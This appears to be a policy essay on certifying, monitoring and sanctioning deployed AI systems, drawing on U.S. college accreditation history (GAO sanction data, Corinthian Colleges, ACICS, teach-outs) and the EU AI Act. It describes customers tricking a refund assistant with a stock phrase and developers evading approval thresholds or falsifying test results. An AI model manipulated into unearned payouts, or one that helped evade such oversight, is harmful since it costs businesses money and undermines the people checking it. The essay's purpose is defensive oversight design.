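| Fix that only removes a power or adds a check | Immediate release, then notice within 24 hours | The same | Waiting would prolong the harm |

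When the assistant starts to propose refunds, the assessor has ten days to answer two main questions. Can a customer talk the assistant into proposing a refund the shop doesn't owe? Can the assistant pay it without an employee's approval? The approval step should be in the payment software, where the assistant can't change it. Instructing the assistant to wait for approval would be much weaker protection.

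As in a staged trial, the shop should collect evidence during this stage before it asks to end employee review. The requirement might be that employees correct no more than five of 1,000 proposed refunds. Even then, the true error rate could plausibly be a little over 1 percent. The assessor should also insert some false claims to check that employees are reading what they review.

Removing the employees also removes a limit on speed. Suppose somebody discovers a phrase that always wins a $50 refund and posts it online on a Saturday night. An employee who approves 60 refunds an hour would probably notice the pattern. An unsupervised assistant could pay out $300,000 to 6,000 people by morning. The full review should set a daily limit on total refunds. If the shop normally refunds about $2,000 a day, a limit of $5,000 leaves room for busy days and caps the daily loss from the trick.

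Change rules need a threshold for growth in usage, even if the assistant stays the same. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about once every five months at the shop's original 20,000 conversations a month, but about twice a month at 200,000.

### Stricter rules after a failure

Colleges on probation already need approval for some changes that others only have to report. In the table, a developer moves to the stricter column for 12 months if it hides a change that needed approval, submits false test results, or misses a serious fault that its own monitoring should have caught. It shouldn't move there for promptly reporting and fixing a fault, because that penalty would give developers a reason to hide faults.

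Under the stricter column, a developer that released nine routine updates a year would have to hold each one for up to ten days, or up to 90 days in total. A competitor in good standing could release the same updates immediately. This difference would give developers a commercial reason to keep honest records, which a fine might not do if the company were rich enough.

Baumhardt similarly asks whether the FDA could refuse a change control plan to a medical device maker with a poor inspection record. There is a good case for refusing, because a plan approved in advance relies on the maker to run the tests properly and abandon any update that fails. If inspectors have caught a company neglecting its records, they have reason to doubt that it will do either.

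### Can developers game the triggers?

Some developers will try to avoid the approval requirement, most simply by dividing one large change into several small ones. If each of nine updates in a year lowered a test score by 0.9 points, none would cross a one-point threshold when compared with the previous update, but the score would fall by 8.1 points in total. The table measures every change from the last full review, so the second update would need approval. CERRE suggests a similar safeguard for the EU, a periodic check on whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, though it warns that this would add to the burden on companies.

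A developer could also call a release a test. Companies often send a new version to some of their customers and compare the results with the old one. CERRE notes that EU law can be unclear on whether this counts as research or as putting the new version into use. A simple limit would be enough for the shop. A test could cover up to 1 percent of conversations for up to two weeks, and an employee would have to approve any refund. Anything larger would count as a release.

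Vague descriptions are harder to prevent. "Improved order handling" could mean a clearer message or access to customers' bank details. The assessor should ask for a list of everything the assistant can read, change or spend, and compare it with last month's. The assessor can also check a random sample of the changes that the developer put in the lowest tier. A developer that put a change in the wrong tier by accident could correct it, but repeated mistakes in its own favor would count as a failure.

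These rules won't catch every evasion, because any threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. But if the threshold is a limit on refunds, the possible loss stays small even when developers do this. Thresholds based on potential harm are therefore safer than thresholds based on the number of changed lines of code or retrained models.

### Fixing a fault without waiting

Delay can be dangerous when a change repairs something. If customers are using a phrase to steal refunds, the developer should block it within hours and explain the change afterward. Existing rules leave some room for this. The EU's general product guidance treats software updates and repairs as maintenance if they don't affect compliance, according to CERRE.

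The table limits the exemption for safety fixes to changes that remove a power or add a check, because these seldom create a new way to lose money. Exempting anything a developer calls a safety fix would be too broad. Even the exempt changes can harm customers. A filter that blocked every message containing the word "refund" would stop the theft, but also turn away people whose parcels never arrived. The assessor should review the fix within ten days, and the shop should give blocked customers a way to reach an employee.

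Sometimes a fault can be fixed only by replacing the model, or the supplier withdraws the old one, as happened to Belo. The developer could then install the replacement immediately, provided that employees approve every refund until the assessor has checked the new model. The shop would need enough trained staff to do this at short notice, which would cost money even in years when nothing went wrong. If it didn't have them, it could stop the assistant from issuing refunds and let it only answer questions.

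### Monitoring that depends on the developer

Continuous monitoring reduces the need for slow reviews, but the developer usually runs the computers that produce the data. The developer could leave out embarrassing conversations or fail to record them. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring show that this is a concern even with a large developer that publishes its own risk assessments.

People other than the developer hold much of the evidence about the shop's assistant. The assessor can pose as an ordinary customer and compare the assistant's answers with the developer's records of the same conversations. The shop's payment company knows how much money went out. If it recorded 2,140 refunds from the assistant in June and the developer's log lists only 2,000, somebody has to explain the 140 missing from the log. The assessor should also treat missing data as a failed condition.

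These checks work less well for a frontier developer that uses a new model only inside the company. Such a model has no outside customers, and no payment company records what it does. The assessor would need something close to a level 3 audit, which isn't possible yet. Until it is, certificates for these models should include a note that the monitoring data came from the developer, and should expire on a fixed date even if no alarm has sounded.

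## Withdrawing approval from colleges and from assessors

An assessor that finds a serious enough problem can withdraw its approval before the expiry date. Withdrawal protects people who haven't yet enrolled in the college or bought the AI system. But it can hurt those who already have, since students lose their federal aid and customers lose a tool their work depends on. Accreditors have struggled with this conflict for decades, and have mostly resolved it by rarely withdrawing approval.

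### From a warning to withdrawal

An accreditor can start with mild measures, such as asking a college for yearly financial reports or renewing its accreditation for a shorter time. Formal sanctions come next. *Higher Education* (2014), a study by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists the definitions of these sanctions that the regional accreditors had recently agreed on.

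| Sanction | Meaning | Effect on students' federal aid |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The college fails one or more standards | None |
| Probation | The college fails one or more standards, and the accreditor is seriously concerned | None |
| Show-cause order | The college must explain why it should keep its accreditation | None |
| Withdrawal | Accreditation ends | Aid normally ends |

The national accreditors had no common definitions, so probation could mean different things at two vocational schools in the same town.

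Withdrawing accreditation, the last step, is far more severe than the others because a college that loses it usually closes, and its students may be unable to transfer their credits. GAO later reported that accreditors may hesitate to withdraw accreditation because of the effect on federal aid. One accreditor's representative told GAO that policymakers complain about too few withdrawals, while people near a college that loses its accreditation may call the decision too punitive.

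Delaying a withdrawal also harms students, though they are harder to see. Suppose a bad college has 2,000 students and enrolls 800 new ones a year. If its accreditor waits two years out of sympathy for the current students, another 1,600 will enroll. An order to stop enrolling new students would protect those 1,600 and let the current students continue, at least while the college could pay its bills without new tuition.

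### The 2014 count of sanctions

GAO found that accreditors issued at least 984 sanctions from October 2009 to March 2014, against 621 schools, or about 8 percent of all schools. Accreditors put 328 schools on probation and withdrew accreditation from 66, which was just under 1 percent. Most of those 66 schools (45) had received an earlier sanction during the same period. The count of milder sanctions is probably too low, because accreditors didn't have to report warnings or show-cause orders to the Education Department.

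Two accreditors sanctioned fewer than 2 percent of their schools, while another sanctioned 41 percent. For-profit schools made up more than 80 percent of the schools that lost accreditation but about 38 percent of those in the federal aid programs.

GAO also tested whether accreditors were more likely to put a school on probation or withdraw its accreditation if its students did badly. It combined several measures, including graduation, dropout and loan default rates, and compared the weakest quarter of schools with the strongest. It found no significant difference overall. Regional accreditors did act more often against schools with weak results, but national accreditors did not. Differences in students' income, race, age and part-time status didn't explain the pattern.

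This result counts against the idea that numerical standards solve the problem, because the national accreditors were more likely to set minimum pass or placement rates. One explanation is that they used figures the federal data didn't include, such as job placement rates. Schools often supplied those figures.

Both kinds of accreditor were more likely to act against schools with weak finances. In fiscal year 2012, 62 percent of withdrawals and 58 percent of probations cited financial problems. Barmak Nassirian, a critic quoted by Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, said accreditors were so unsure about academic quality that they had taken "the accounting path out". He is partly right, since accreditors told GAO that finances were easier to judge. But a college that runs out of money can close in the middle of a term, so checking its accounts also protects students.

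### Later counts and quiet correction

Later studies reached similar conclusions with different methods. *Report on Oversight of College Academic Quality by Higher Education Accreditors* covers roughly 40,000 accreditor actions from 2012 to 2021. In fewer than 3 percent of them, accreditors disciplined a college for poor outcomes or weak academic programs. Colleges with low graduation rates, high default rates or low earnings were no more likely to face discipline than average ones.

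The later report found that the seven largest accreditors were particularly unlikely to act over quality. This seems to contradict GAO's more favorable finding about the same group, but the two studies measured different things. GAO looked at withdrawals and probations for any reason and compared the weakest colleges with the strongest, while the later report looked at the stated reason for each action and compared weak colleges with average ones. The later report's 40,000 actions also appear to include routine business, so discipline would look like a small share even at a strict accreditor.

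The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, found that national accreditors had sanctioned 14 percent of their institutions, while regional accreditors had sanctioned 4 percent of theirs. GAO had put both figures at about 8 percent. The think tank wanted accreditors to use the same terms for sanctions, which would at least make such counts comparable.

Withdrawal may once have been more common. According to GAO's *School Accreditation*, seven accreditors ended the accreditation of 315 for-profit schools between fiscal years 1985 and 1989. That is nearly five times as many as GAO later found among all types of schools over a slightly shorter period. The total doesn't show how many of the 315 had taught badly.

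Accreditors have a reasonable reply to these counts. An official from their association told GAO that some accreditors would work with a school to improve a program instead of sanctioning it. If an accreditor phones a college about its failing nursing program and the college hires better instructors, students benefit and no sanction appears in the data.

But an accreditor that ignored the nursing program would leave the same record. Accreditors could support their claim by publishing, without names, how many private requests they made each year and how many colleges had fixed the problem 12 months later. The new federal rule partly addresses this problem. From July 2027, accreditors must keep a public record of their actions on each college, including decision letters, for at least five years, according to the U.S. Department of Education. That record still wouldn't include requests made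 by phone.

### Corinthian Colleges

Corinthian Colleges, a for-profit company in California, ran about 100 campuses under the names Everest, Heald and WyoTech. It received about $1.4 billion a year in federal student aid. Its accreditors included a regional accreditor and two national ones, the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) and the Accrediting Commission of Career Schools and Colleges, which sets minimum placement rates.

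California's attorney general sued Corinthian in October 2013, alleging that it had lied about how many graduates found jobs. The Education Department asked the company for its placement records and was not satisfied with the answers. In June 2014 the Department began delaying aid payments by 21 days. Corinthian had so little cash that the delay threatened to close every campus at once, with about 72,000 students enrolled. The Department released $16 million to keep the campuses open, and the company agreed to sell or close them.

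A non-profit student loan company bought more than 50 of Corinthian's campuses in early 2015. That April the Department fined Heald nearly $30 million for misstating placement rates. It found that Heald had paid temporary agencies to employ graduates on its own campuses, sometimes for only two days, and had counted them as placed. Less than two weeks later, Corinthian closed its last 28 campuses, which were still accredited and had about 16,000 students.

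A minimum placement rate could not protect students when the college invented part of the rate. But in October 2013 a state attorney general accused the company of doing this, and the accreditors could have phoned a few hundred graduates and employers to check. If the answers had confirmed the accusation, the accreditors could have stopped the worst programs from enrolling new students a year and a half before the company closed.

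Students at the closed campuses could generally either give up their credits and have their federal loans canceled, or transfer the credits to a similar program and keep the debt. In 2022 the Department canceled the remaining federal loans of everyone who had attended Corinthian since 1995, about 560,000 people who owed $5.8 billion. Taxpayers therefore paid much of the cost of the delay, and former students had waited at least seven years for help.

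### How ACICS lost recognition twice

Corinthian's collapse drew attention to ACICS, which then accredited about 245 colleges, many of them for-profit. ACICS's recognition by the Education Department changed several times over the next six years.

| Date | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Education Secretary John King ends recognition | Widespread failure to meet federal criteria, including on monitoring colleges and checking their data |
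| March 2018 | A federal judge sends the case back | King had not considered tens of thousands of pages of evidence from ACICS |
| April 2018 | Secretary Betsy DeVos restores recognition for the time being | The court's ruling |
| November 2018 | DeVos restores recognition and allows 12 months to fix the remaining faults | ACICS met 19 of the 21 criteria in dispute |
| June 2021 | A senior official ends recognition again | Poor monitoring of colleges and inadequately prepared reviewers, among other failures |
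| August 2022 | Deputy Secretary Cindy Marten rejects the appeal | ACICS still did not comply |

Between the third and final decisions, reporters found that ACICS had approved Reagan National University, where they could find no students.

The pattern fits the changes of president, but politics doesn't explain all of it. King's department also made a procedural mistake that gave ACICS a good case in court. An overseer that wants its decision to last has to read everything the assessor submits and respond to it in writing, even when the conclusion seems obvious.

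Federal law lets colleges keep their aid for up to 18 months after their accreditor loses recognition, so after the 2016 decision, ACICS's colleges had until June 2018 to find another accreditor. They also had to report their progress and prepare plans for their students in case they found none. Many moved to other national accreditors, and some closed.

Education Corporation of America, which ran Virginia College and several other chains, was one of those that had trouble moving to another accreditor. One turned down Virginia College in May 2018. The college's federal aid would have ended the next month, but ACICS had regained recognition in April, so the college could keep enrolling students who used that aid. In December ACICS suspended the company's accreditation, and the next day the company announced that it was closing about 70 campuses, with nearly 20,000 students.

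A June deadline would also have hurt students, but the college and its accreditor would have had months to prepare for it. The reversal removed the deadline, though doubts about the college remained. DeVos could have restored ACICS's recognition and still limited enrollment at colleges that another accreditor had just rejected.

By August 2022 ACICS accredited only 27 colleges in the federal aid programs, and they again had 18 months to find another accreditor. The second withdrawal of approval was much less disruptive because most colleges had already left. A long, uncertain process can lead colleges to leave a bad assessor gradually, but the stronger ones probably find it easiest to leave, so students at the weaker ones bear most of the risk.

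### Teach-outs

The usual way to protect students from a closure is a teach-out. A teach-out plan lists a college's students and programs, along with other colleges that offer similar programs. In a teach-out agreement, another college promises to take the students. A plan alone may not protect students when their college closes, because the other colleges it lists may have no room or may never have agreed to help.

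The Department of Education's 2019 rules set out the duties of colleges and accreditors in teach-outs. The October 2026 rule changes those duties starting in July 2027. The department and Penn Hill Group describe the main changes.

- **Earlier plans.** A college must submit a plan within 30 days of certain warning signs, such as probation, an auditor's doubts about its finances or a move to provisional certification for federal aid.
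- **Agreements instead of plans.** A college needs an agreement when its accreditor acts to withdraw accreditation, when it loses its state license, when it decides to close without teaching its own students to the end, or when the Department puts it on stricter payment terms. The current rule asks for an agreement only "if practicable".
- **Money as a substitute.** A college that can't get an agreement within 30 days must explain why, and may have to provide financial protection such as a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay.
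- **Records.** The plan must explain how students will get their transcripts after a closure.
- **Fewer conditions on the receiving college.** The rule drops specific requirements, including that the receiving college can offer a similar program nearby. The agreement must still meet the accreditor's standards and treat students fairly.

The move from plans to agreements is an improvement, but a college has to negotiate them when everybody knows it is in trouble and its bank is least willing to help. Agreements would be easier to collect from healthy colleges, perhaps in pairs that promise to take each other's students. Dropping the condition about location could also leave a nursing student with an offer from a college 300 miles away.

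The rule also makes withdrawal slower in some cases. When a college challenges the loss of its accreditation, the Department may continue its aid until arbitration and court review end if a cutoff would cause immediate and irreparable harm. This protects good colleges from an accreditor's mistake, but it could also let a bad one enroll students for another two or three years. The Department should therefore limit the continued aid to students who have already started.

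When an accreditor loses recognition, other accreditors must have a faster process for accrediting its colleges, according to Penn Hill Group. This would have helped the better colleges that ACICS accredited. The new accreditor should still look first at whatever the old one neglected.

Massachusetts is trying to warn students before a college reaches this point. *Massachusetts beefs up closure warnings for at-risk colleges* (Unglesbee, 2026) reports that private colleges in the state must tell students by December 31 if the college might fail to meet its financial obligations within 18 months. A warning can drive students away and make closure more likely. But both current and prospective students need to know, and a student with one year left may sensibly choose differently from one deciding whether to enroll.

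### What happens to certificates under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers failures by both AI systems and their assessors. If a system fails, the notified body that assessed it can restrict, suspend or withdraw the system's certificate. The notified body must take proportionality into account and give reasons. The developer can avoid the sanction by fixing the problem before a deadline set by the notified body, and can also appeal.

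If the assessor itself loses its approval, the rules try to separate sound certificates from bad ones.

| What happens to the assessor | What happens to its certificates |
|---|---|
| The authority suspends or restricts its approval | They can stay valid if the authority confirms within a month that they pose no risk and sets a timetable for repairs. They can also stay valid if the assessor issues no relevant certificates during the suspension and somebody competent monitors the existing ones |
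| The authority withdraws its approval | They stay valid for nine months if a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another assessor takes immediate responsibility and finishes its own assessment within 12 months. The authority can extend the nine months in steps of three, up to 12 months more |
| It chooses to stop this work | They can stay valid for nine months if another assessor agrees in writing to take over |
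| It issued some certificates improperly | The authority must require it to suspend or withdraw them within a reasonable time |

The nine-month period is shorter than the 18 months American colleges get, and its conditions are stricter. An AI developer in Europe needs a new assessor to take responsibility at once, whereas a college could spend most of its 18 months without a new accreditor accepting it, as Virginia College did.

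That is safer for the public but may be hard to do. Europe has been slow to approve assessors for AI, and a competitor may not want to take on 30 unfamiliar systems from a firm that has just lost its approval for careless work. If no assessor takes them on, sound certificates will lapse along with the bad ones. The authority also has up to three months to report on how the loss of approval affects the certificates, which is a long time for a hospital that relies on one.

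### What a customer needs when a system loses its certificate

Suppose the pharmacy chain's AI assistant answers 3,000 questions about medicines a day. If the assistant's certificate ends suddenly, the chain can't simply return to the way it worked before, because its pharmacists have time for only 1,200 more questions a day.

The chain first needs notice. The assessor should tell the chain directly, on the same day it tells the developer, because the developer has a reason to delay or soften the news. A college, by comparison, has seven business days to tell students about a decision to withdraw its accreditation. The notice should name the affected functions and state whether the problem lies in the assistant or only in the auditor's work.

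The chain also needs a fallback that it has tested. Pharmacists who can handle 1,200 questions a day could take all those about combining drugs or children's doses, while a recorded message gives opening hours and refill instructions. The chain should turn the assistant off for one quiet day every few months to see whether this works. It may find that questions about drug combinations alone come to 1,500 a day, more than the pharmacists can handle.

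How long the chain may keep using the assistant should depend on why the certificate ended.

| Reason | Existing customers | New customers | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor lost its approval, and nobody knows of a fault | Continue, with weekly spot checks | None | 30 days to find a new auditor, and nine months for the new audit |
| The developer hid a change | Continue only with functions that pass a new test within a week | None | 90 days for a full review |
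| One function has a serious fault | Stop using that function | None for that function | Until it passes a new test |
| The whole system poses an urgent danger | Stop the same day | None | Until a full review is complete |

Emergency orders, in the last row, need their own safeguards because they can ruin a developer. Two senior people at the assessor should have to agree that waiting would probably cause serious injury or a large loss. The developer should get a hearing within three days after the order takes effect.

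Sometimes switching a system off is more dangerous than leaving it on. If a hospital uses AI to sort emergency calls and has no staff trained to do it by hand, suddenly switching the system off could kill people. The assessor could then allow a few more days of use, with a nurse checking every decision. But the hospital should not get this exception twice, because it will have had time to train somebody after the first emergency.

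### Why milder sanctions have to come first

Suppose a fault in a certified system costs customers $200,000 a month, and the developer needs six months to fix it. Customers will lose $1.2 million waiting for the fix, but withdrawing the certificate would force them to replace the system at once, at a cost of $3 million. An assessor who cares about the customers will leave the certificate in place, and a developer who expects this has little reason to fix the fault quickly.

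A ban on new customers, by contrast, does almost no harm to existing ones, but the developer might lose $500,000 a month in sales until it fixes the fault. The assessor can use the ban without hurting the people it is trying to protect, so the developer will take the threat seriously.

The Education Department imposed a similar sanction in October 2026, when it barred the National Accrediting Commission of Career Arts and Sciences from accepting new members. The commission, which accredits more than 1,000 programs and institutions, had argued that losing recognition would be catastrophic for students, Moody reports. Officials rejected the idea that it was too big to fail, but they chose the freeze over withdrawing recognition, which their advisers had backed by 9 votes to 3. The freeze halted about 300 applications, and the commission has 12 months to correct its faults.

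It is too early to know whether the commission will improve. The freeze does little to help students already at the commission's weakest schools, and officials will face the same difficult choice if nothing has changed in a year.

An AI assessor needs these powers in its first contract. Before a developer has a certificate, it wants one and will probably accept a clause that allows a sales freeze. Once 4,000 businesses depend on the product, it can refuse to sign, and the assessor's only remaining threat would hurt all 4,000. Customers also need to know the possible sanctions when they buy, so that they can plan a fallback for each. The contract could set out these steps:

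1. A public warning names the fault and gives a date for fixing it.
2. If the developer misses the date, it can't add customers or functions.
3. The assessor restricts the faulty function, for instance by requiring a person to approve each answer.
4. The assessor suspends the certificate, and customers begin moving to their fallbacks.
5. The assessor withdraws the certificate.

Each step should follow automatically after a missed deadline unless the assessor publishes a reason for waiting. In an emergency, the assessor could go straight to the fourth or fifth step.

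The overseer of auditors needs a similar sequence, starting with a freeze on new clients and a retest of recent audits. It also needs a way to move clients if an auditor fails. Every auditor could keep its working files in a form that another auditor can use and store a copy with the overseer. Somebody would still have to pay for the new audits, which would cost $2 million if the failed auditor had 40 clients and each audit cost $50,000. An annual charge of $5,000 per client would raise only $200,000 a year from that auditor, but $2 million from ten auditors of that size. The overseer should start collecting the charge with the first certificate, while there are still few clients to move.
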